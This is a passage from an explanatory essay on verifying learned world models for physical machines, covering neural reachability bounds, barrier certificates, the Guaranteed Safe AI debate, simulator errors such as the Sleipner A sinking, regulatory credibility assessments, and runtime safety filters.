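$$T(x,t)\approx \bar T(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i(t)\,\phi_i(x),$$

where $\bar T$ is the average temperature, each $\phi_i$ is a fixed pattern and $c_i$ is its strength at that moment. Ten patterns or fewer were enough. To predict the effect of a new cooling setting, the model only has to predict how those few strengths will change.

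The model also came with an a priori error estimate, calculated before the prediction is used, which depended on where the requested conditions lay relative to the recorded ones. Ghosh reports an uncertainty of a few percent within the recorded range. Outside it, the uncertainty rose to about 10%, with larger errors possible in particular places, and the predictions were reliable for only some tens of seconds ahead. Using the model and its error estimate, the controller cut cooling energy by tens of percent compared with cautious fixed settings.

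This shows that a controller can use an error bound on real hardware, but the evidence is limited. Ghosh developed a similar framework in a Georgia Tech thesis, *Transient reduced-order convective heat transfer modeling for a data center*, so he is largely assessing his own line of work. The tests covered one facility, and another would need its own calibration experiments. The few-percent figure holds "at high confidence", so it is weaker than a limit that can never be exceeded. Servers overheat in particular places, so the larger local errors matter more for safety than the 10% figure.

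The short horizon is a common problem. *Error Estimation for Reduced-Order Models* describes an earlier method that estimates error by treating the system as linear around its starting point. Its estimates hold for only a few time steps, because the linear approximation fails once the system moves far enough from that point. Fixed patterns also represent strongly nonlinear behaviour poorly, and neural networks do this much better. However, Ghosh knows of no accepted way to give a neural model the same kind of advance certificate.

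### Reachable sets for neural networks

However, programs can bound what a neural network will predict. A reachable set contains every state that the network could predict from a given range of starting states. Computing this set exactly is usually too hard, so programs compute a larger set guaranteed to contain it.

The simplest approach passes a range of values through the network one operation at a time, but the computed range quickly becomes wider than the true one. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input $x$ between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but this method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, and in a rollout it becomes part of the input to the next step.

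A method called CROWN reduces the slack by keeping track of how the outputs depend on the inputs. For a network $\hat f$ and a box of inputs, it finds two linear functions that provably enclose the output:

$$\underline{W}x+\underline{b}\ \le\ \hat f(x)\ \le\ \overline{W}x+\overline{b}.$$

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines CROWN with Taylor models, which represent a set as a polynomial plus an interval large enough to cover the polynomial's error. The program runs on a graphics processor and is fast enough for a planner to use while a robot is moving.

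Their largest test was a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. The reachable set for two seconds of flight took about 0.2 seconds to compute and, in the position variables, was on average 1.37 times as wide as a set estimated from 100,000 sampled trajectories. Sampling misses some extremes, so the true excess is smaller. The bounds were looser for a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables. Over one second of movement, the computed range for the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and almost twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced both ratios to about 1.5.

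The method performed much worse over longer horizons. In tests on a quadrotor with a neural controller, over horizons up to five times the usual length, it returned an infinitely large set for 42% of trajectories without splitting and 24% with it. For the finite sets at the longest horizon, splitting reduced the typical volume from about 19 times the sampled volume to about 6 times.

Shen and Chou also trained networks to be easier to verify by adding a penalty for large reachable sets. The penalty made the sets much tighter but slightly reduced accuracy. It is a soft penalty, but the guarantee holds however well it works, because the program still computes a sound set for whatever network training produces. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) goes further by changing the network's structure. Its networks can be split into parts that only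 rise or only fall as each input rises, so evaluating them at the ends of the input ranges gives a bound directly. With 100 inputs, these bounds stayed much tighter than those from a standard method, which grew explosively.

All these systems are small compared with the learned simulators now attracting attention. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that sound reachability analysis scales only to neural controllers with hundreds of neurons, not to motion planners with millions. The neural model in Shen and Chou's speed test had 288 hidden neurons. A video model, by comparison, has to predict a sequence of images, and even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for the most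 advanced AI systems.

There is also a theoretical obstacle. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) considers models in which a neural network gives the rate of change of the state. Even with only five state variables, it is NP-complete to decide whether a step-by-step simulation enters a given region within a set number of steps, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This assumes that the number of steps is no larger than the size of the problem's description, and the problem is harder still for larger numbers. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

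This doesn't contradict the 72-variable result, because Shen and Chou answer an easier question. Their set may be larger than necessary, so when it touches an unsafe region, nobody can tell whether the model's own predictions would too. A planner can choose another action, but the harder the problem, the more often it will reject safe actions.

A reachable set for a neural model covers what the network can predict, and the real system may do something else. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees hold for the learned dynamics, and suggest adding a measured allowance for the network's error. Suppose the network is wrong by at most $\delta$ in a single step, and that two real states a distance apart can be at most $L$ times as far apart one step later. Then after $n$ steps (for $L\neq 1$) the prediction is wrong by at most

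$$\delta\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

If $\delta$ is one centimetre and $L$ is 1.1, the bound is 16 centimetres after ten steps and nearly 12 metres after fifty. Everything in this formula can be proved except the values of $\delta$ and $L$, which describe the real system.

### Certificates that a checker can verify

A certificate can prove safety without computing every reachable state. One kind, the barrier certificate, is a function $B$ of the state that is zero or less at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe state. If the system starts in a permitted state, $B$ cannot rise above zero as the system moves, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

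The braking car has a simple one. Let $d$ now be the distance to the obstacle and take

$$B(d,v)=\frac{v^2}{2\times 0.3\,g}-d.$$

At 20 metres per second and 68 metres away, $B$ is just below zero. If the car reaches the obstacle while still moving, $d$ is zero and $B$ is positive. While the car brakes, $d$ shrinks at a rate of $v$ and the first term shrinks at a rate of $\mu v/0.3$. If $\mu\ge 0.3$, the first term shrinks at least as fast as $d$, so $B$ stays below zero and the car never hits the obstacle. Unlike a reachable set, this proof has no time horizon.

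Finding a suitable certificate $B$ for a complicated machine can be very hard, so researchers train a neural network to propose candidates and use a separate program to reject bad ones. Ammann argues that this lets AI do the difficult search while people need to trust only the small checking program.

Checking a certificate can take a lot of computation, however. The car's certificate takes only a few lines of algebra, but when $B$ is a neural network, the checker has to verify that network's behavior over a whole region of states. In a test by *SCORE* (2026), methods that combined neural certificates with a logic solver could handle only two state variables within ten minutes. The paper's own method reached 500, but it gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof, and the test system was linear. Complicated motion is another difficulty. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates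 for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that it affects the size of the network a certificate needs more than the number of variables does.

### Where the bounds come from

Andrew Dickson makes the main objection to this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about a mathematical model, and a model of a physical system is always simplified and uncertain. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers proved that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but the proof didn't cover the landing, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson adds that a strong proof about the physical world would need detailed data on starting conditions, which is rarely available. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

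The friction range in the braking example has this weakness. The lower bound of 0.3 on $\mu$ comes from measurements on a number of roads, not from Newton's laws, and the next road may be icy. If $\mu$ is 0.1, the car needs 204 metres to stop. The planner left only 68 metres, so the car hits the obstacle even though the planner's proof contains no mistake.

Ammann answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but thinks the critics ask too much of it. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature or requiring every starting condition. If the model might be wrong, a monitor can compare its predictions with incoming data and switch to a more cautious controller when they don't match. Guarantees over short periods can be useful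 too. If a simple backup controller can bring the machine to safety, the proof has to show only that the next few steps won't put the machine in a state the backup can't recover from.

One of her examples supports a different conclusion. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot won some of its matches against people. As she notes, nobody had certified the error of that approximation. So the robot is evidence that a rough model can be good enough for its task, as people who trust measured reliability believe.

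Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives another reply in the comments on Dickson's article. He argues that physicists already have precise laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules. He adds that no one has to verify arbitrary machines, because engineers can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter objects that engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental laws. They use approximations suited to one application, fit them to measurements, and add large safety margins for whatever the models leave out. Friction is an example, since engineers look up or measure its coefficient rather than deriving it. But Omohundro's point about design still holds. A factory can keep its floor dry and its robots slow, which makes a friction range much easier to defend there than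 on a public road.

A harder problem is that a bound may be valid but too wide to use. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that sound models of this kind can be both feasible and informative. The same commenter thinks that planning to monitor the system makes no sense if it already has a guarantee, but a proof that assumes $\mu\ge 0.3$ is a good reason to watch for ice. The objection about width is more serious, especially where people are involved. A pedestrian who can run at 8 metres per second could be anywhere within 24 metres after three seconds, and a car that allowed for all of those positions could hardly drive down a busy street. Its designers therefore have to assume that people on the pavement usually stay there, which is not a law of physics and is sometimes false.

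Biology may be even harder. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that some of the proposed proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This suggests that for a surgical robot, bounding the force at an instrument's tip is far more realistic than bounding the patient's response to it.

Learning an error bound from data is still difficult. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) notes that current estimates of a learned model's error tend to be overcautious, and often assume that the data will keep the same distribution or that the machine has already explored every state. In his example, a delivery robot trained in a warehouse's main corridor finds a promising shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contained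 none of the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants error estimates that update as the robot learns, so that a verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified, but this is a research proposal, not a working system.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann expects these assumptions to need more scrutiny as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because a faster proof search doesn't show that the friction range is right. If one road in 10,000 is more slippery than the proof allows, the car has no guarantee on that road. But testers have less to measure, because they need to know how often friction falls below 0.3 rather than how a black-box simulator behaves on every kind of road and for every plan that a search might pick.

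## The case that approximate models with measured reliability are enough

Engineers design aircraft, bridges and medical implants with models they know to be inexact. They do so because, as NASA (2026) explains in its handbook on simulation, nobody knows everything about a real system, no computer could include every variation of it, and needless detail adds cost and distracts from the question the model is meant to answer. People who think measured reliability is enough would treat learned simulators the same way. They would state what a model is for, measure its errors in that use, and accept it if the errors are small and rare enough.

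If a world model is judged by its measured reliability, an occasional physically impossible prediction counts as one more error. Accepting such errors gives up less than it seems to, because physics engines, the usual alternative to learned simulators, also violate the physical laws programmed into them.

### How conventional simulators break physical laws

A mass on a frictionless spring keeps the same total energy forever. Let $x$ be its distance from the resting position, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ the rate at which it oscillates, so that its acceleration is $-\omega^2x$. The simplest way to simulate it, the explicit Euler method, treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each short time step $h$:

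$$x_{n+1}=x_n+hv_n,\qquad v_{n+1}=v_n-h\omega^2x_n.$$

The energy is proportional to $E=v^2+\omega^2x^2$. Putting the new position and velocity into this formula gives

$$E_{n+1}=\big(1+(h\omega)^2\big)E_n,$$

so every step creates energy from nothing. With $h\omega=0.01$, a single step adds only 0.01%. After 10,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, the energy has grown 2.7-fold and the spring swings 65% wider than it did at the start.

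A small change to the program removes the drift. If the program updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position, the quantity $v^2+\omega^2x^2-h\omega^2xv$ stays constant. At the same step size, the energy wobbles by about half a percent either way, however long the simulation runs. This method is the simplest symplectic integrator, a class of methods astronomers use to simulate planets over millions of years.

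Another method, the implicit midpoint rule, computes the velocity and force from the average of the old and new states. It conserves the spring's energy exactly, but its predictions can still be wrong. With a coarse step of $h\omega=0.5$, the simulated spring runs 2% slow, so after 16 oscillations it is about a third of an oscillation behind the real one. Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden showed in 1988 that, for most systems more complicated than a spring, no fixed-step method can be symplectic and also conserve energy exactly unless it already follows the true path. These methods also help less when there are friction and collisions, because the real system then loses energy and the simulator must reproduce that loss accurately.

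Robot physics engines violate physical law in a different way when they simulate contact. They let solid bodies overlap slightly and use the overlap to calculate the force that pushes them apart. This avoids the problems that come with treating bodies as perfectly rigid. When a perfectly rigid box lands on a perfectly rigid floor, the force on it jumps instantly from zero to whatever stops it. Once friction is included, the equations for rigid contact can have several solutions, or none.

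In the simplest version, the floor acts as a very stiff spring. If its stiffness is 100,000 newtons per metre, a 10 kg box sinks about a millimetre into it. Making the floor 100 times stiffer reduces the overlap to a hundredth of a millimetre, but the box then vibrates ten times as fast, so the simulator needs time steps a tenth as long. MuJoCo's contact model is more elaborate, but it also accepts some overlap so that the calculation always has exactly one answer.

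Read literally, a rule that a model must never break a physical law would therefore ban MuJoCo. Supporters of the rule can allow a numerical tolerance, as ARYA's written checks do, but they then have to decide how large a violation is harmless, which depends on the use. A millimetre of overlap between simulated objects doesn't matter for a robot stacking boxes, but it could matter a great deal for one operating on an eye.

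### The loss of Sleipner A

An error in a conventional model can also be large enough to destroy a structure. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord while its builders were lowering it to prepare for fitting the deck. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells with triangular shafts, called tricells, between them. Seawater filled the tricells as the base went down and pressed outwards on their walls until one gave way. Within two months, Statoil, the state oil company, blamed design errors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

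The designers had calculated the forces by finite-element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and uses a simple formula for the stress in each. Their pieces were too large around the tricells, so the program understated the shear stress in the walls by 47%. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the contractor confirmed this explanation by testing eight full-scale sections.

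The error also violated a physical law. In any structure at rest, the internal forces must balance the loads. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out that standard finite elements generally satisfy this condition only approximately. Engineers use smaller elements to reduce the imbalance. A hand calculation could have exposed the problem at Sleipner. The water's total push on a wall panel depends only on the depth and the panel's size, and if the panel is supported equally at both ends, each end must carry half of that push. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the platform, adds that engineers can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be.

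So the accident is good evidence for checking a model's output against physical laws, but much weaker evidence for banning approximate models. A more careful finite-element analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had actually failed at 65. That analysis was also approximate, but its error was small enough for the purpose.

A wider design margin would also have helped. The failed wall had no stirrups, the steel loops that resist shear, because the analysis had made them look unnecessary. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that the tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the builders had extended the stirrups higher up the wall or made another set of steel bars half a metre longer. Designers of such platforms now allow for the method's known weaknesses. For Draugen, another Norwegian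 platform, *Design analysis and code checking of a large reinforced concrete structure* describes separate local calculations wherever the main analysis was known to be inaccurate.

### Errors that shrink on demand

Sleipner's designers could have found their mistake by dividing the walls into smaller pieces and rerunning the analysis. If the answer had changed a lot, they would have known that the first mesh was too coarse. Most learned simulators have no equivalent test, which is the best reason to trust conventional simulators more, even though both break physical laws.

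The test works because mathematicians know how fast the errors of conventional methods shrink. Suppose a simulator with step size $h$ gives the answer $A_h$, and the exact solution of its equations is $A$. For a method of order $p$ and small enough steps,

$$A_h\approx A+Ch^p,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $h$. Halving the step halves the error of the explicit Euler method, for which $p=1$. It cuts the error of the widely used fourth-order Runge–Kutta method by a factor of 16. Nobody needs to know $A$ or $C$ to estimate the error that remains, because two runs are enough:

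$$A-A_{h/2}\approx\frac{A_{h/2}-A_h}{2^p-1}.$$

For the spring, making the Euler steps ten times shorter reduces the energy gained over the same 16 oscillations from 172% to about 10%.

Developers of learned simulators can add data and computing power instead. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, notes that Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, found that both improve its world model predictably. But this trend in average performance does not give the error on a particular icy bend, and nothing ensures that the error will approach zero as the network grows. If the recordings contain no information about a lorry's load, a larger network cannot recover it. Training a second network for comparison is a poor substitute for rerunning a simulation with smaller steps, because two networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake.

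The advantage of conventional solvers is limited, however. Smaller steps bring the simulator closer to the exact solution of its equations, but those equations may not fit the real system.

Engineers therefore separate verification from validation, as the US Food and Drug Administration's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024) explains. In verification, they check whether the software solves its equations correctly and how large the numerical error is, which requires no real-world data. In validation, they check whether the results match reality. Convergence theory gives conventional simulators a real advantage in verification, but validating any simulator requires comparing its predictions with measurements.

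### What a match with measurements can prove

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that no amount of comparison with observations can prove a model of a natural system true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is known. A groundwater model depends on the properties of rock that nobody has drilled, so the system it describes is always open. A correct prediction doesn't prove the model true either, because a different model could have made the same prediction, and two errors in a model can cancel out.

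Suppose, for example, that a real car takes half a second to react and then brakes on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.5, while a simulator assumes a full second and a coefficient of 0.66. At 72 km/h, the real and simulated cars both stop in about 51 metres, so the results match closely in a test at that speed. At 108 km/h, the simulator's stopping distance is about 7 metres too short.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that measurements can only partly confirm a model, and that models are mainly useful for helping people think about a system. A successful test therefore doesn't justify using a model anywhere. The same limit applies equally to a proven error bound, since the friction range in the proof also comes from a limited set of measurements. Engineers don't usually claim that a model is true anyway. NASA defines validation as finding out how accurately a model represents the real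 world for its intended uses, so a match at 72 km/h would support only uses near that speed.

Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling* (2016) that scientists adjust a model until it fits the thing they are studying, but engineers can also adjust the thing until it fits the model. Engineers can do this with machines but not with aquifers. Silicon is physically messy, yet manufacturers build chips that follow a simple model of digital logic billions of times a second. Lee therefore values simple, deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input, even when the physical system is not deterministic.

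He also identifies limits that better modelling cannot remove. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, computers cannot represent continuous quantities exactly, and deterministic models that combine Newton's laws with sudden events, such as collisions, leave some outcomes undecided.

Collisions between three balls illustrate the last limit. Suppose a 2 kg ball sits at rest on a frictionless track, and a 1 kg ball approaches from each side at 1 metre per second. If the left ball arrives slightly first, the rapid series of bounces that follows leaves the middle ball rolling left at 0.37 metres per second, and if the right ball does, the middle ball rolls right at the same speed. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy exactly. If the two balls arrive at the same instant, conservation allows either outcome, among others.

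A simulator could obey both conservation laws here and still send the ball the wrong way. A better solver would not help, because the result depends on a difference in timing too small to measure. An engineer who needs the ball to roll left would put a barrier on the right, applying Lee's idea of fitting the machine to the model.

### Judging a model fit for one use

Because nobody can prove a model true, engineers assess whether it is credible for a stated purpose. The FDA issued guidance on doing this for medical devices in November 2023. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The guidance has nine steps, which FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan illustrated with a metal implant that might crack under repeated loading. In outline, a manufacturer does the following:

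1. It states a precise question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load is precise enough.
2. It describes the context of use, meaning what the model covers and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the implant, engineers might combine simulated stresses with fatigue tests on real samples.
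3. It assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how badly a wrong decision could hurt a patient.
4. It plans the evidence and matches the rigour to the risk. A low-risk use might need a comparison with one physical sample, and a high-risk use a comparison with a statistically meaningful number.
5. It explains, before gathering the evidence, why the plan should be enough. The FDA recommends asking for its opinion at this stage.
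6. It gathers the evidence, judges whether the results really do support the intended use, and writes a report.

None of these steps requires the model to obey its equations exactly. Software usually cannot solve the equations exactly, so the FDA recommends some evidence about numerical error, as well as some about agreement with real data. If a manufacturer cannot achieve the plan, it can narrow the context of use, according to slides about V&V 40 on the IMAG wiki. That changes the risk and therefore the evidence needed. A simulation too crude to replace fatigue tests may still be good enough to choose which implants to test.

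The best-known success of this approach predates the guidance. In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal trials for testing the software that controls an artificial pancreas. Its 300 virtual patients are sets of equations for how glucose and insulin move around the body, with different values for each patient. The equations reduce the body to a few compartments, and until 2013 they also left out the hormonal response that protects people from very low blood sugar. The simulator was still useful for rejecting dangerous control software early. Software that passed was then tested in people, so the simulator was not the final safety check.

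The FDA's 2023 device guidance offers no precedent for accepting a learned simulator, because it excludes purely data-driven models and covers only the first-principles parts of hybrid ones. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft on drugs and biological products, does propose a similar process for AI models, ending with a decision on whether the model is adequate for its context of use.

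NASA's rules for simulations grew partly out of the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 with seven astronauts on board. A piece of foam had struck the wing at launch, and engineers estimated the damage during the flight with a program called Crater. The accident investigators found that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the program. Crater's result suggested serious damage, but engineers discounted it because the program usually overestimated damage. They had no sound basis for interpreting a result so far outside the program's tested range.

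NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) rates the importance of a model by the consequences of a wrong decision and by how much the decision depends on the model. At the highest level of dependence, engineers have no data from the real system, no data from a similar one and no other model. The standard also grades the evidence for a model on several scales from 0 to 4. Two of them correspond to the two questions about solvers and reality:

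| Level | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reliable methods cover the whole model, and all errors meet the requirements | All outputs match the real system across its full range, in its real environment |
| 3 | Rigorous methods cover the whole model, and all important errors meet the requirements | All key outputs match the real system in a representative environment |
| 2 | Documented methods cover every feature, and most important errors meet the requirements | Key outputs match a sufficiently similar system |
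| 1 | Informal checks cover some features | The concept behind the model suits the problem and agrees with available knowledge |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

NASA advises against combining these grades into one score, which could hide poor validation behind excellent verification. A physics engine with a carefully tested solver could earn a 4 for verification but only a 1 for validation if nobody had compared it with the real machine.

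The 2026 handbook applies the same assessment to machine-learning models that support critical decisions. A learned substitute for a slower simulator inherits all of that simulator's assumptions and limitations and adds its own. NASA wants evidence that the training data include both normal and abnormal conditions, that the network has not learned coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the model fails on noisy inputs. It also warns that assessment may be difficult or impossible when a developer keeps the training data secret. A company that builds on someone else's video model may therefore be unable to complete the assessment, however well the model performs.

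### The rules for automated driving

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires a credibility assessment for any simulation model a manufacturer uses to get a fully automated vehicle approved, and it does not exclude learned models. The manufacturer must define what the simulation will be used for, state its assumptions, record where its data came from, and then work through three kinds of evidence.

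The verification evidence covers the software and its numerical errors. Manufacturers must document suitable checks on the code, which can include repeating runs at finer resolution and comparing results with exact solutions. They must also search the range of inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic. Numerical errors are acceptable if they are too small to affect validation. The manufacturer also varies the simulator's parameters to find which matter most.

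To validate the simulation, the manufacturer compares simulated and real quantities, such as vehicle positions, speeds and when braking begins, and must justify the difference it will tolerate. It may test the sensors, the vehicle and the surroundings separately or together, and the approval authority may run its own physical tests.

In the last part, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, works out how it affects the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary. For example, if the predicted stopping distance is 40 metres, give or take 3, the car should not pass a test that requires it to stop within 42 metres. The assessment ends by defining the conditions in which the simulator can serve as evidence.

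Learned simulators can meet some of these requirements easily. For example, the regulation requires random simulations to be repeatable, and a developer can usually achieve this by saving the random numbers used in each run. Searching for unrealistic behaviour is much harder when the input is a stream of camera images. It seems impossible for any simulator to meet in full the requirement that the manufacturer's chosen validation scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way outside them. As Oreskes and colleagues argued, tests inside a range cannot prove how a model performs outside it.

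The regulation doesn't rely on simulation alone. It also requires manufacturers to pass physical tests, report serious accidents without delay, and show each year that their vehicles perform on the road as the original assessment predicted. It defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, so it doesn't demand a system that never fails.

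When the European Union introduced driverless vehicles, it also limited how many people an undetected error could affect by capping registrations of each type at 1,500 a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the cap for cars that park themselves, at no more than 30 km/h, but does not change the rules on simulation credibility.

The UN's forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The UN (2026) notified governments of one of them, draft Regulation No. 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Assessors may run some confirmatory tests in simulation, within the simulator's scope and capability,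 according to *ADS* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a proposed explanation of the draft. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises the accompanying guidance, which covers how to assess a simulator's credibility.

These rules support the idea that an approximate model can be good enough for a stated use. But the manufacturer chooses the scenarios, proposes the tolerance and writes most of the documents. An authority with little experience of learned simulators might find it hard to tell whether the tolerance is sensible or just convenient for the manufacturer.

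### One failure in a billion hours

Airliner certification gives a much stricter figure for how rare a failure should be. US and European guidance says that each failure condition that could destroy an aircraft should have an average probability of no more than about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The figure comes from accident records and a rough calculation. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them involved failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them:

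$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

This is a precedent for accepting a non-zero probability of an irreversible disaster, even when hundreds of lives depend on a system.

Engineers establish the figure by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating the rest from the design, because flying one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 114,000 years. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in ten billion. The calculation depends on independence, so engineers look hard for anything that could disable both systems at once, such as debris from a burst engine cutting through both sets of pipes. The rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

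Software has no comparable failure rate because a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, whereas a part wears out at random. Aviation guidance therefore does not assign probabilities to software errors. It requires more rigorous development and checking as the consequences of an error increase. Developers of the most critical software must trace every requirement to code and tests.

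Someone who wants to use a learned world model in an aircraft can cite aviation's tolerance of risk but not its method of measuring that risk. A neural network is software, and its mistakes are not random in the way a worn bearing's failure is. No line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "predict a longer stopping distance on ice" either. The argument that it is safe would therefore have to rely more on measured reliability than it does for conventional flight software.

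### What driving companies do with learned simulators

Driving companies that use learned simulators mostly don't use them to control cars. Waymo generates dangerous scenes that its cars rarely encounter and uses them for testing. Tran describes how Wayve generates synthetic driving, including emergency braking and other cars cutting in suddenly, to train and test its driving software. In these roles, a simulator's wrong predictions can affect a car on the road only through the software that the simulator helped to train or test.

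The published evidence about these simulators is less than the rules for vehicle approval would require. Waymo's announcement of its simulator based on Genie 3 shows generated scenes and explains how engineers control them, but gives no error rate. Waymo has published a more quantitative test for a different kind of simulator, which predicts how road users move without generating images. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), by Nico Montali and colleagues, describes a public competition in which each entry produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene. The score compares the simulated speeds, accelerations, distances and collisions with those in the recording.

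That score matters because a simulator in which other drivers brake unrealistically hard would give false results. But a simulator could score well on average over ordinary traffic and still make large errors in the seconds before a crash, because those seconds make up very little of the recorded data.

Wayve's published measurements have a similar gap. Its finding that performance improves predictably with more data and computing power is based on how well the model predicts recorded driving. For a later model, GAIA-2, Wayve measured how closely generated video resembles real video and whether vehicles appear where the instructions specified. A video could score well on both measures and still show a car stopping too quickly on a wet road.

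When a simulator is used for testing, it is more useful to measure whether software that fails in simulation also fails in reality. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports progress on this for robots. The company recreates a real task in simulation, runs the same control software in the simulation and on the real task, and finds that the simulation predicts which software will do better and in which conditions it will fail.

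A simulator that gets only the ranking right is accurate enough for some decisions but not others. Suppose it estimates that two versions of the software have failure rates of 1% and 2%, when the real rates are 5% and 10%. It ranks the versions correctly, so developers can use it to decide which one to improve. But its estimates are a fifth of the real rates, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether either version is safe to release.

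Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* proposes that the duty to validate a learned simulator should depend on what people use it for, and should begin when its predictions move equipment, inform a safety decision or support a certificate. The developer would have to show where the simulator stops being reliable, and someone would need the authority to stop using it there.

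Such a rule would be easiest to satisfy for everyday driving. A company could film cars cutting in on a dry test track, reproduce each manoeuvre in the simulator and compare the braking distances. It could do the same on wet roads and, with more difficulty, on ice. But it has no practical way to stage the tornadoes and elephants in Waymo's simulations, so those scenes would be the hardest to validate.

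## The case for placing the guarantee outside the model

Nobody would need to check every prediction a world model makes if its mistakes could never cause a machine to move unsafely. People who would put the guarantee outside the model try to prevent such movements by placing a simpler component between the planner and the motors. For example, a warehouse robot could plan its routes with a video model in which boxes sometimes pass through shelves, as long as a separate program keeps the robot from driving into a shelf.

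Control engineers call this runtime assurance. According to the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. Runtime assurance lets engineers use a new controller sooner, because its safety depends on the component that checks it.

### Propose, check, take over

The machine repeats the same steps many times a second:

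1. The planner proposes an action. It may use a learned world model, and nobody has to prove anything about either.
2. A monitor works out where the action would take the machine, and whether a simple backup controller could still bring it to safety from there.
3. If the backup could, the machine carries out the action. If not, the backup takes over, or the monitor makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the machine safe.

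The monitor and the backup together form a safety filter. The backup can be as simple as braking to a stop, which makes it much easier to verify than the planner.

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of recoverable states. From any of these, the backup avoids every failure and ends somewhere the machine can safely stay, such as at a standstill. If $f$ is the real dynamics, the filter accepts action $u$ in state $x$ only when

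$$f(x,u)\in\mathcal{C}.$$

Suppose the machine starts in $\mathcal{C}$. An accepted action keeps it there because the filter has checked that the next state is in $\mathcal{C}$. The backup keeps it there too, because running the backup from a state where it reaches safety leads only to other such states. So the machine never leaves $\mathcal{C}$, whatever the planner proposes.

This argument does not depend on the world model. If the argument's assumptions hold, the filter blocks dangerous actions despite rare violations of physical law across a large fleet, even when a planner searches for those violations. The filter also protects against a driving policy that learned unsafe behavior in a faulty simulator, because it checks actions regardless of their source. But that protection is lost if engineers used the same simulator to approve the filter.

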